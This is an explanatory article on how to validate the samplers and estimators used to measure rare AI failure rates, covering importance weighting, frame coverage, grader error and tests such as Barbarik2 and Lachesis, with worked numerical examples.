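# Validating the samplers that choose test cases for estimating AI failure rates

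## What a test-case sampler does and what makes its estimate unbiased

An AI system's failure rate is the share of its uses in which it fails, for example by giving a wrong answer, helping with a crime or deleting a user's files. Evaluators can't check every use, and before release there are none to check, so they run the system on a limited number of test cases and estimate the rate from the failures they count. The test-case sampler is the procedure that picks those cases. It may be a random draw from old chat logs or a learned model that selects inputs likely to cause failures. A poor sampler can produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Validating a sampler means finding out how far its estimates are from the true rate, and under what circumstances.

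Even very low failure rates are worth estimating, because a heavily used system can still fail regularly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That system will produce about one harmful output every day.

### The parts of an estimate

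A failure rate is an average over a target population, meaning the full collection of inputs, with their frequencies, whose failure rate the evaluator wants to know. Usually that is deployment, the real use of the released system. Write p(x) for the share of the target population that input x makes up, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then

μ = Σ p(x) f(x),

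with the sum running over all inputs.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. For them, f(x) is the result of a single attempt, and μ averages the chance of failure on each input. That chance can be small without being zero. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model took the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers let it answer each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and estimate how often the model's possible continuations contain a failure. A deployment rate must also average over the prompts that users send, and a test-case sampler picks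 those prompts.

The sampler can only draw from the inputs the evaluator has. Survey statisticians call this collection the sampling frame. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames*, a guideline for official surveys, defines a frame as any list, material or device that identifies the members of a population and gives access to them. In AI evaluation, the frame is rarely the same as the target population.

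A forecast that OpenAI made for its model GPT-5.4 shows all the parts of such an estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often the model would misbehave in ChatGPT after release, so their target population was a set of future conversations. Their frame was recent ChatGPT traffic with an earlier model. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data for improving models, and it excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, requests through the API or the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. The sampler drew user messages uniformly from this frame, and the new model wrote the next reply to each. A grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether a response is a failure. Here it was another OpenAI model with fixed instructions for each of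 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The estimator is the rule that turns the graded results into a number. Williams and colleagues could use the simplest one, the share of replies that the grader flagged.

### Plain and weighted estimates

That simplest rule, failures divided by tests, is right on average whenever the sampler draws inputs with the same frequencies as the target population. Often evaluators would prefer to draw differently, spending more of their tests where they expect failures. The distribution they then draw from is the proposal distribution, q(x). Counting failures in such a sample would overstate the rate, since the sampler went looking for them, so each failure has to count for more or less than one. Its importance weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), the input's probability in the target population divided by its probability under the proposal. With n draws x₁ to xₙ, the weighted estimate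 is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

An input that the sampler picks ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth. The expected value of a single term, over draws from q, is

E[w(x) f(x)] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)
= Σ p(x) f(x) = μ.

An average of n such terms has the same expectation, so the weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true rate over many repeated runs. The proof doesn't require q to be a good guess at where failures lie. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

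The proof requires q(x) to be above zero for every input that occurs in the target population and makes the system fail, because the first sum can only run over inputs that the sampler is able to pick. If the sampler can never pick some failing input, the estimate falls short by that input's share, p(x), however many tests the evaluator runs. Owen (2018) gives this condition in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, along with a stricter and safer one, that q(x) be positive wherever p(x) is. Evaluators do not know in advance which inputs fail, so the stricter condition is the one they can arrange. A common way to meet it is to mix the two distributions. If one draw in ten comes from p, the sampler can pick every input in the target population and no weight can exceed 10.

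The weights depend only on the inputs. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) points out that an evaluator can control which inputs reach the grader but not the verdicts, so the proposal may change only how inputs are selected. The formula also assumes that p is known, which may be true for past traffic, but p is never known exactly for future use.

Survey statisticians have used the same idea since *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). The Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses each unit's inclusion probability, πₖ, which is the chance that unit k ends up in the sample at all. It estimates a population total by adding up yₖ/πₖ over the sampled units, where yₖ is the quantity of interest, so a household with a one-in-fifty chance of selection stands for fifty households. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*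 calls 1/πₖ the design weight and shows that when all units have equal chances, the formula reduces to the sample average scaled up to the population. For a failure rate, yₖ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and dividing the estimated total by the population's size gives the rate. Importance sampling and Horvitz-Thompson both divide by the chance of selection, but importance sampling uses the probability on each draw, while Horvitz-Thompson uses the probability of ever being in the sample.

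The self-driving company Waymo estimates rates this way. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage sampler. Waymo cuts its driving logs into short segments, and a machine-learning model gives each segment a probability of being simulated with the new software. Software then flags candidate events in the simulations, such as the car holding up traffic, and each candidate has a second probability of being sent to human reviewers, who act as graders. The segment's overall chance of selection is the product of the two probabilities, and each confirmed event counts as one divided by that chance.

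Every true event needs a positive chance of selection, but a segment whose simulation produces no flagged candidate has no chance of reaching a reviewer. The estimate is therefore unbiased only if the flags catch every true event. Chen and colleagues state this as an assumption and add that it could be relaxed by giving unflagged segments some chance of review. Reviewers would then spend time on segments that are almost all uneventful, which is presumably why the assumption is there.

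### Right on average, and right this time

Bias is the average estimate over many repeated runs, minus the true rate. An evaluator normally has only one run, and an unbiased estimator can be far off in that run. It can even be far too low in nearly every run, if the rare overestimates are large enough to balance the rest. Variance therefore matters too. It is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own mean, and its square root is the standard error. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, judge estimators by the mean squared error, which is essentially the bias squared plus the variance. By that measure, unbiased estimators differ only in their variance.

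Evaluators usually report a confidence interval along with the estimate, and the interval can be wrong even when the estimate is unbiased. A 90% interval should contain the true rate in 90% of repeated runs, a share called interval coverage. In simulations with a known rate, Chen and colleagues found that one common method, the Poisson bootstrap, missed the true rate in close to 100% of runs when the sample contained very few confirmed events. The method builds its interval by randomly repeating or dropping the events in the sample. With no events to repeat, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which implies certainty that the system never fails.

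### Why rare failures call for weights

For plain random sampling the standard error is √(μ(1−μ)/n), which for small rates is nearly √(μ/n). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work out what this implies for a system that fails once in 100,000 tries. To get the standard error down to one in a million, a tenth of the rate itself, an evaluator needs

n ≈ μ/(standard error)² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷,

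or ten million random tests. Owen's slides give the general rule: a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about 100 divided by the rate. At one failure in a billion that is a hundred billion tests. If each test needs a human verdict, the sums become hopeless much sooner. Marchant and Rubinstein note that when the cases of interest turn up once in a million, a random sampler must collect about a million labels before it meets the first one. The complaint is still current for language models: Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call direct random sampling highly inefficient for rare failures.

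In principle, weighted sampling can give an estimate with zero variance. The best proposal is q(x) = f(x)p(x)/μ, which picks only failing inputs, each in proportion to its frequency, so every term in the estimate equals μ. Building this proposal requires knowing μ and which inputs fail. Practical methods try to approximate it, and how well they succeed depends on how tightly the failures cluster.

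Kim and colleagues tested this on school arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each problem. On one problem, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, came from versions containing the same number. Uniform sampling needed 156 times as many test inputs as a learned proposal to reach the same interval width. On another problem, the model failed more often, 2.59% of the time, but its failures were spread more evenly over the possible values, and the learned proposal saved almost no test inputs. A proposal can also concentrate on the wrong cases. In one experiment by Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, with 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling did no better than random sampling and perhaps slightly worse (a relative efficiency of 0.92 ± 0.07).

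### A population of a million requests

In a made-up population of 1,000,000 equally frequent requests, 100 make the system fail, so the true failure rate is 100 per million. A filter marks 10,000 requests as risky, including 20 of the 100 that fail. The other 80 are among the remaining 990,000. The filter is informative, because the requests it marks fail about 25 times as often as the others, but it misses four out of five failures.

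A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Owen's rule for a 10% standard error requires a million random tests, which equals the total number of requests.

Suppose instead that the evaluators stratify, meaning they divide the population into groups and sample each one separately. They test 2,000 risky requests and 50,000 of the others, never the same request twice, and find four failures in each group, which is almost exactly the number expected.

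| Group | Requests | Failures (true) | Tests | Failures found | Requests each test stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Rest | 990,000 | 80 | 50,000 | 4 | 19.8 |

The stratified estimate takes the failure rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of the population:

0.01 × (4/2,000) + 0.99 × (4/50,000) = 0.0000992,

or 99.2 per million. Horvitz-Thompson weights lead to the same place, since 4 × 5 + 4 × 19.8 makes 99.2 failures in the million. So do importance weights, which come to 0.26 for a risky request and 1.03 for any other. Dividing eight failures by 52,000 tests without weights would have given 154 per million, half as much again as the truth.

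The estimate of 99.2 is so close to the true 100 that it makes the method look more accurate than it is. Given the true rates in the two groups, the standard error of this design is about 40 per million, compared with about 43 for a simple random sample of 52,000 tests. Extra tests in the risky group improve precision only for the 20 failures in that group. The estimate for the other 80 depends on four observed failures, and observing only three would have lowered the total estimate to 79. If the evaluators had tested only risky requests, they could not have selected the 80 failures elsewhere, and the estimate would have averaged 20 per million at any sample size. Adding a few tests outside the group would make the estimator unbiased again, but nearly every run would still give an estimate that is far too low.

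### What can be wrong

An estimate like this one can go wrong in four ways, and a check that detects one of them may miss the others.

A software fault or a badly shuffled list can make the real selection probabilities differ from the recorded ones, which are used to calculate the weights. If risky requests in the example were selected with probability one in ten but recorded as one in five, each risky failure would count for 5 requests instead of 10. The estimate would then average 90 per million, and the error would not be apparent from that number.

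An estimator can be unreliable at the sample size in use even when the sampler draws test cases exactly as stated. Unbiasedness means only that the estimate would be correct on average over endless repetitions. With a modest number of tests, a few heavily weighted failures can dominate the estimate or never appear, and an interval formula that works for hundreds of failures may be inaccurate for three. According to Yang and colleagues, the typical cause in language models is a proposal distribution that makes failures common overall but gives too little probability to some that matter under the original distribution. Those failures rarely appear, and they carry enormous weights when they do.

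The frame may also differ from real use. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* attributes such differences to members of the population that are missing from the frame, entries in the frame that do not belong to the population, and entries that do not match members one to one. ("Coverage" here is unrelated to interval coverage.) OpenAI's frame for GPT-5.4 consisted of messages that people had written to an older model, and it included no conversations with attached files. A sampler that draws perfectly from such a frame gives the right rate for the frame, but the sampler's records cannot show how far that rate is from the rate in deployment.

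Finally, the grader may make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimate. If the grader in the example catches all 100 true failures but wrongly fails one good response in 10,000, it adds about 100 false failures per million and doubles the measured rate. An unbiased sampler will, on average, reproduce this doubled rate, because it estimates the rate the grader would report after judging the whole population. The grader therefore has to be validated separately from the sampler, though its errors limit the accuracy of every rate the sampler helps produce. Williams and colleagues accordingly define their reported rates as the outputs of fixed grading procedures, which they had validated but which might still be imperfect.

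## Testing whether a sampler draws from the distribution it claims

A test-case sampler is a program whose specification is the distribution it is supposed to draw from. That distribution may give every request in a log an equal chance, or it may follow the selection probabilities the sampler records for calculating weights. Before running any AI system, evaluators can draw many test cases and check whether their frequencies fit the specification. Drawing a case usually takes far less work than running a model on it and having a person judge the result, so the check can use many more cases than the evaluation itself. It can reveal wrong selection probabilities, but not a difference between the sampling frame and real use.

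### A test on group counts

Suppose a sampler is meant to draw uniformly from a log in which 40% of requests are about coding, 30% writing, 20% health and 10% law. The evaluators draw 1,000 requests and count how many fall into each group.

| Group | Expected | Drawn | (Drawn − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 420 | 1.00 |
| Writing | 300 | 310 | 0.33 |
| Health | 200 | 205 | 0.13 |
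| Law | 100 | 65 | 12.25 |

Pearson's chi-square statistic is the sum of the last column, 13.7. With four groups and a correct sampler, it averages 3 and reaches 13.7 or more in only about 0.3% of runs, so the evaluators have good reason to suspect a fault. Nearly all of the total comes from the legal requests, so they can look there first. Perhaps the sampler skips long documents.

The test uses only group totals, so a sampler that picked the same legal request 100 times would still get a perfect count for that group. Smaller groups help, but Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* that the test becomes unreliable when any expected count falls below five. Treating every input as its own group therefore takes at least five draws per input. That is often feasible for a log of a million requests, which needs five million draws, but a trillion possible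 inputs would need five trillion.

### The cost of a large input space

A scenario generator with 40 yes-or-no settings has about a trillion possible outputs. For spaces of this size, another test needs fewer draws. It counts how often two draws are the same. A uniform sampler produces fewer matches on average than any other sampler on the same inputs, so an excess of matches suggests that the sampler is not uniform.

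The expected excess depends on how far the sampler is from uniform. The usual measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs.

With 100 million draws from a trillion inputs, a uniform sampler should produce about 5,000 matching pairs, give or take about 70. A sampler at distance 0.1 from uniform should produce at least 5,200, a large enough difference to tell the two apart. With 10 million draws, the expected numbers are 50 and 52, give or take 7, so the test can't reliably distinguish them.

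Testing uniformity over k inputs to within a distance ε generally takes on the order of √k/ε² draws. For a trillion inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁶/0.01, or 100 million. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proves that counting pairs of matching draws achieves this rate. An earlier lower bound shows that no test relying on plain draws can beat it by more than a constant factor. The formula is only a rough guide because it omits a constant, which is 3,200 in the paper's proof. Testing against a specification that isn't uniform takes about as many draws, again up to a constant factor.

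A random number generator can produce 100 million draws in well under a minute. Many samplers are far slower because they have to solve a hard constraint problem to find each valid output. They can also have far more than a trillion possible outputs. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (*On Testing of Samplers*, 2020) note that more than 2⁷⁰ is not uncommon. For 2⁷⁰ outputs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than three trillion draws.

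### Restricting the sampler to two outputs

Meel, Pote and Chakraborty's method, Barbarik2, avoids this problem by making the sampler choose between two outputs at a time. It applies to samplers that draw solutions of a logical formula. A generator of driving scenarios could work this way, using a formula to rule out impossible combinations such as snow at 30°C. Each solution has a weight, and the sampler should draw each solution with probability proportional to its weight. These weights specify the target distribution and are not importance weights.

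1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and another from a reference sampler that is known to be correct. If the tested sampler is far from its specification, it produces some solutions too often and others too rarely. The first draw is likely to be one of the overproduced solutions, and the second one of the underproduced.
2. Rewrite the formula so that only these two solutions remain. The rewriting adds some extra variables, so that the new formula still looks like an ordinary problem and a bad sampler can't easily behave well on it by accident.
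3. Run the tested sampler on the new formula many times and count how often it returns the first solution. The two weights determine how often it should.
4. If the share is too high, reject the sampler. Otherwise start again with a new pair, and accept the sampler if no pair leads to a rejection.

With two possible outputs, the problem is no harder than checking a coin for bias. At the settings Meel and colleagues used in their trials, comparing two solutions of equal weight takes about 6,200 draws, and the test rejects the sampler if the first solution makes up more than about 58% of them. The test runs for at most 14 rounds, and none of these figures depends on the number of solutions to the original formula.

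The number of draws needed depends on the ratio between the two weights. If the first solution has 100 times the weight of the second, a correct sampler returns it 99% of the time, and the test has to distinguish a share of 99.2% from one of 99.4%. That takes more than 11 million draws. In the worst case, the number of draws grows with the square of the tilt, Meel and colleagues' term for the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. The tests usually needed far fewer draws, because extreme pairs are rare and the test stops at the first bad pair. On a formula with a tilt of about 400 billion, the theoretical limit was 6 × 10²⁷ draws, but Barbarik2 rejected one faulty sampler after 14,012.

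Barbarik2 has two guarantees, which use different measures of distance. If the sampler gives every solution a probability within a fraction ε of the correct one, the test accepts it with high probability. If the absolute differences between the actual and correct probabilities add up to η or more, the test rejects it with high probability. For samplers in between, either verdict is possible. In the trials, ε was 0.1, η was 1.6 and "high probability" meant at least 80%. A sum of 1.6 is a total variation distance of 0.8, so an 80% chance of rejection was guaranteed only for grossly wrong samplers.

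The rejection guarantee also assumes that the sampler treats the two solutions in the rewritten formula as it did in the original. Meel and colleagues call this subquery consistency and say that nobody knows how to test for it. Their results suggest that it often holds well enough. Across 72 benchmark formulas, Barbarik2 rejected wQuicksampler, a fast sampler with no theoretical guarantee, on 68 and accepted it on four. It rejected wSTS, another sampler without a guarantee, on 62, accepted it on seven and ran out of time on three. A third sampler, wUniGen, is proven to produce output that is close to correct. It could handle only 35 of the formulas, and Barbarik2 accepted it on all 35.

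### Seven uniform samplers

Barbarik2 needs a correct reference sampler. The reference can be slow, so it can be used to test a faster sampler, but an error in the reference makes the verdict unreliable. Zeyen and colleagues found reason to worry about such errors when they tested seven samplers that are supposed to draw every solution of a formula with equal probability. Their tests used no reference sampler.

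Their main collection had 195 formulas, many of which describe the valid configurations of real software such as Linux. They also generated three sets of 300 small random formulas with 30 variables each. They applied five tests, one of which was the chi-square test with a separate count for every solution. The other four used coarser summaries: whether the number of variables set to "true" is even or odd, how often each variable is true, how many variables are true in each solution, and how many draws are repeats. For each test, they combined the results across a collection into a single verdict at the 1% significance level.

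| Sampler | Tests failed, main collection (of 5) | Tests failed, random formulas (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| KUS | 3 | 0 |
| QuickSampler | 5 | 12 |
| Smarch | 4 | 4 |
| SPUR | 4 | 7 |
| STS | 4 | 7 |
| CMSGen | 5 | 15 |
| UniGen3 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the seven samplers failed on the main collection of formulas. One was SPUR, which has a theoretical guarantee of uniformity and, according to Zeyen and colleagues, serves as a reference sampler in Barbarik. Such a guarantee applies to the algorithm, and the program that implements it can still contain bugs. UniGen3 passed every test, but Zeyen and colleagues had limited the main collection to formulas it could sample within ten minutes and a modest amount of memory, so its results don't show whether it would pass on harder ones.

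A sampler can pass every test on easy formulas and still not be uniform. KUS passed all 15 tests on the small random formulas, but on the main collection it set individual variables to true with the wrong frequencies, among other faults. It still passed the chi-square test on individual solutions there, which sounds like the most thorough of the five tests. But that test needs so many draws that it finished on only 27 formulas for KUS, compared with 192 for the test of variable frequencies. Zeyen and colleagues recommend using small random formulas to eliminate bad samplers quickly, then testing the rest on a varied set of real formulas.

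STS passed the same chi-square test with a p-value of 1.000, which should raise suspicion because random draws rarely produce counts that even. A one-sided test detects only counts that are too uneven, so a sampler that avoids repeats will pass.

These are significance tests, so a sampler that fails one is probably not exactly uniform, but the result does not show how far off it is. With enough draws, a chi-square test will reject a sampler for a deviation too small to matter to any failure rate.

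### Testing the test with deliberate bugs

One way to check a test is to put bugs into a correct sampler on purpose and see whether the test finds them. With a sampler of unknown quality, nobody can tell whether the test's result is right. It also helps to try edits that leave the sampler's output unchanged, because a test that rejects every sampler would find every bug too.

*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called Lachesis. It checks samplers for standard distributions over whole numbers, such as the binomial and the Poisson, and works even when the possible outputs have no upper limit. Lachesis restricts a sampler to an interval of outputs, whereas Barbarik2 restricts it to two outputs. Many of these samplers convert a random number between 0 and 1 into an output, so limiting the range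 of the starting number limits the output to a matching interval. The tester needs access to the sampler's code to do this.

To find out how often the sampler produces a number x, Lachesis starts with an interval covering the whole range. It draws a number from the interval, then shrinks the interval to reach only as far from x as that number. It repeats this until only x is left. Rarer numbers take more steps. The average number of steps is the natural logarithm of 1/P(x), where P(x) is the sampler's probability of producing x, so an output with a probability of one in a thousand takes about seven steps on average.

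Lachesis does this for a batch of the sampler's own outputs and compares each estimate with the claimed probability, Q(x). The average of

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

over outputs drawn from the sampler is exactly the total variation distance between P and Q. The cost depends on how smoothly the probabilities change from one number to the next, and the size of the output space matters little. On binomial samplers, Lachesis was on average more than 1,000 times faster than an earlier method.

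In the trials, Lachesis was supposed to have at least a 90% chance of accepting any sampler whose probabilities were all within 2% of the claimed ones, and at least a 90% chance of rejecting any sampler at a distance of 0.5 or more from the claimed distribution. Bhattacharyya and colleagues made their bugs by changing constants in the code, such as 1.15 to 13.15. They ran every version with 50 parameter settings.

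| Version | Runs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, correct | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Binomial, five buggy versions | 250 | 2 | 248 |
| Poisson, correct | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Poisson, three buggy versions | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Poisson, two versions labelled harmless | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Four apparent errors in 600 runs is a good record. The single rejection of a "harmless" version may not be an error. That edit added 10 to a constant that centres the draws, which probably shifts most outputs up by about 10. This hardly matters for a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100,000, whose standard deviation is 316. But the rejection came at the smallest mean tested, 1,000, where the standard deviation is only 32 and the shift would put the sampler at a distance of roughly 0.1 from its specification. Lachesis's guarantee does not cover distances of that size. Lachesis accepted the same version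 at a mean of 3,020, where the distance would be about 0.07.

The same average works for language models if both sets of probabilities are available. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* to compare two models, or two installations of one model. About 600 texts of any length are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 90% confidence. Without the probabilities, the number of texts needed would grow exponentially with their length. Such comparisons are useful for samplers built on language models because different serving software can produce different distributions from identical model weights. Probabilities recorded on one system may therefore give wrong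 importance weights for texts drawn on another.

### Tolerances and missing targets

A sampler that passes one of these tests may still be wrong by as much as the tolerance allows. If its total variation distance from the specification is 1%, the expected unweighted failure rate can be off by up to one percentage point. An error of that size hardly matters when the true rate is 20%, but when the true rate is one in ten thousand, the sampler may never draw a failing case.

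In the earlier example of a million equally frequent requests, 100 made the system fail. Suppose a bug stops the sampler from ever picking those 100 and spreads their share evenly over the rest. The sampler's distance from its specification is then 0.0001, which is a hundredth of a 1% tolerance. It should pass the test, yet evaluators who use it will estimate a failure rate of zero every time. With only a million requests, they could find the bug by drawing 20 million times and looking for requests that never come up. With a trillion inputs and a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula for uniformity testing gives 100 trillion draws. Counting draws from a region where evaluators already expect failures takes far fewer, but it won't show whether the sampler misses failures they did not expect.

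A limit on the relative error of every probability would give better protection. If each input's probability were within 10% of the claimed value, the expected failure rate would be within 10% of the true one, however rare the failures. Barbarik2 and Lachesis are designed to accept samplers that meet this kind of limit, but they do not certify that an accepted sampler meets it.

All these tests also need a stated distribution to test against. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats verifying a language model's output as comparing it with a known reference distribution. An evaluator who asks a model to write realistic user requests usually hasn't specified a distribution, so there are no expected counts to compare with the results. When the instructions do state a distribution, models tend to follow it badly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang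 (2026) asked six models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. Those two positions alone contribute about 519 to the chi-square statistic, and a total above 11.3 is enough to reject an even spread at the 1% level. The distribution can also shift with the wording of the request. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), listing the same five options in a different order changed which ones the models favoured.

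## Building a population whose failure rate is known

A sampler can pass every test of its draws and still give poor estimates, because those tests don't involve failures. Evaluators can check the estimates more directly by running the sampler and its estimator on a reference population, which is one whose failure rate they already know. They then compare the estimate with the reference rate, the rate they treat as the population's true failure rate. They can establish a reference rate by calculation, by running every input, by drawing far more cases than a normal evaluation would, by reusing a dataset that people have labelled, or by training a failure into a model. Each method leaves a different error in the reference rate.

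### Functions with an exact answer

A formula can take the place of the AI system. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes three such formulas. Each takes two independent numbers, a and b, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each formula "fails" when a weighted sum of a and b is more than ten standard deviations above its mean, so all three have the same failure rate, p ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

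Wu and Hilton use the formulas to explain an estimator called Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It collects n samples, splits each into a part a and a part b, and pairs every a with every b to make n² artificial samples. The pairing helps only if both parts contribute to the failure.

| Failure rule | Samples needed to see failures | For this p |
|---|---|---|
| a > 10 | 1/p | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| a + 2b > 10√5 | 1/p^(5/9) | 7 × 10¹² |
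| a + b > 10√2 | 1/√p | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |

An exact rate has no error beyond rounding, so a persistent gap between it and the average estimate must come from the sampler or the estimator. This makes formulas good for finding wrong weights and programming mistakes. Evaluators can also choose a formula that defeats a sampler. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Evaluators can't use formulas to learn where a real model's failures lie.

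### Running every input

If a system always gives the same output for the same input and accepts few enough inputs, evaluators can test every input and count the failures. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) does this with small image classifiers that have a planted fault, which makes them answer with a fixed target label when a picture is changed in a certain way. The researchers apply each candidate change to all 9,000 test pictures outside the target class and count it as working if the classifier gives the target label for at least 8,100 of them. The result is exact only for those 9,000 pictures.

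Evaluators can also enumerate just one layer of a problem completely. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) defines the failure risk of an AI-written computer-aided design program as the share of all its valid edits on which it crashes, times out or gives a wrong shape. Running every edit gives that program's risk exactly. But the failure rate of the model that wrote it is also an average over tasks and over the programs the model might write for each task, so evaluators still have to sample tasks and programs.

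### Nine arithmetic templates

Language models answer partly at random, so running every input once isn't enough to measure their failure rate. Kim and colleagues therefore stored many answers to every version of their nine arithmetic templates. In one template, somebody mixes sugar and water in a given ratio. Three names, three drinks, 15 values for each side of the ratio and 50 for the amount make 3 × 3 × 15 × 15 × 50 = 101,250 versions, and a formula supplies the right answer to each. They stored 16 answers per version from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 32 from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 40 from gpt-oss-20b, all small models. For gpt-oss-20b, that is about four million answers per template.

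A failure in this study is a wrong majority vote among K answers, and ties count as failures. To simulate a vote, a program picks a version at random and draws K of its stored answers with replacement. The reference rate is the share of failures in one billion simulated votes.

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a billion votes contain about 100,000 failures, so the random error in that rate is small, with a standard error of 0.3% of the rate. A larger error may come from the stored answers. If Qwen gives the same wrong answer to some version 20% of the time, a fresh vote among 16 answers would fail about 0.7% of the time, but votes resampled from 16 stored answers would fail about 4% of the time on average. This happens because the 16 stored answers sometimes include six or seven wrong ones by chance, and resampling then draws wrong answers at that higher rate. More resampling can't remove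 this error. The comparison between samplers is still fair, since both draw on the same stored answers, but the reference rate describes those answers and may differ from the rate the model would show with fresh ones.

The sampler under test learns its proposal distribution as follows:

1. Make every value of every placeholder equally likely and test a batch of 500 to 100,000 versions.
2. Take the failures, count each according to its importance weight, and work out how often each value appears among them.
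3. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, or leave it alone if the batch had no failures. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix in uniform sampling for 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws.

The savings in test inputs that Kim and colleagues report already account for the inputs used for learning. The 156-fold saving mentioned earlier was for Gemini on a template about harvesting fruit, and it depends heavily on the size of the vote. Kim and colleagues also checked the coverage of their confidence intervals over 100 repeated samples.

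| Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving with 10% uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
| 8 | 0.127% | 2.75 times |
| 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |

Larger votes filter out occasional slips and leave the mistakes that the model makes consistently. With 16 answers per vote, nearly all of Gemini's failures on this template came from one multiplication, 35 × 43, which occurs in 150 of the 81,000 versions. A proposal that adjusts each number separately can easily find such a spot. No other combination of model and template had savings above about 17-fold, and many had savings below threefold. These figures also use the batch sizes that turned out to be best, so an evaluator who has to choose a batch size beforehand may save less.

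Ten of the 27 combinations of model and template had no failures in votes of eight. Kim and colleagues left nine of them out of the savings results and kept the tenth only for votes of four, where some failures occurred. For combinations without failures, they give an upper limit on the failure rate of 5.3 per million, based on a million simulated votes. That limit applies only to the stored answers, since resampling adds no information about answers the model never gave. The exclusions matter because the paper's goal is "five-nines" reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest rate it estimates is 1.7 in 10,000, which is 17 times higher. Any combination at five nines would probably have been excluded for having no failures, so the study doesn't test the method at the reliability in its title.

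### Formally specified inputs

When there are too many inputs to run, evaluators can still define the input distribution exactly and draw a very large number of samples from it. Wu and Hilton did this for three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, unconnected English words, and capital letters following "He screamed:". Each position in the input is sampled independently, and the models always choose their most likely next token. The goal is to estimate the probability that this token is a particular target token.

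For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often each token came out. They then usually picked 256 target tokens with measured rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimators had a budget of about 65,000 model runs per target, too few for plain sampling to see most targets even once. There were four:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling favours individual input tokens that tend to raise the model's score for the target.
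- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition applies the pairing trick to the model's internal activations just before the output.
- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the tail.

The baseline was a single constant guess for all targets. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the reference rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

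p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two rates. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
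| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

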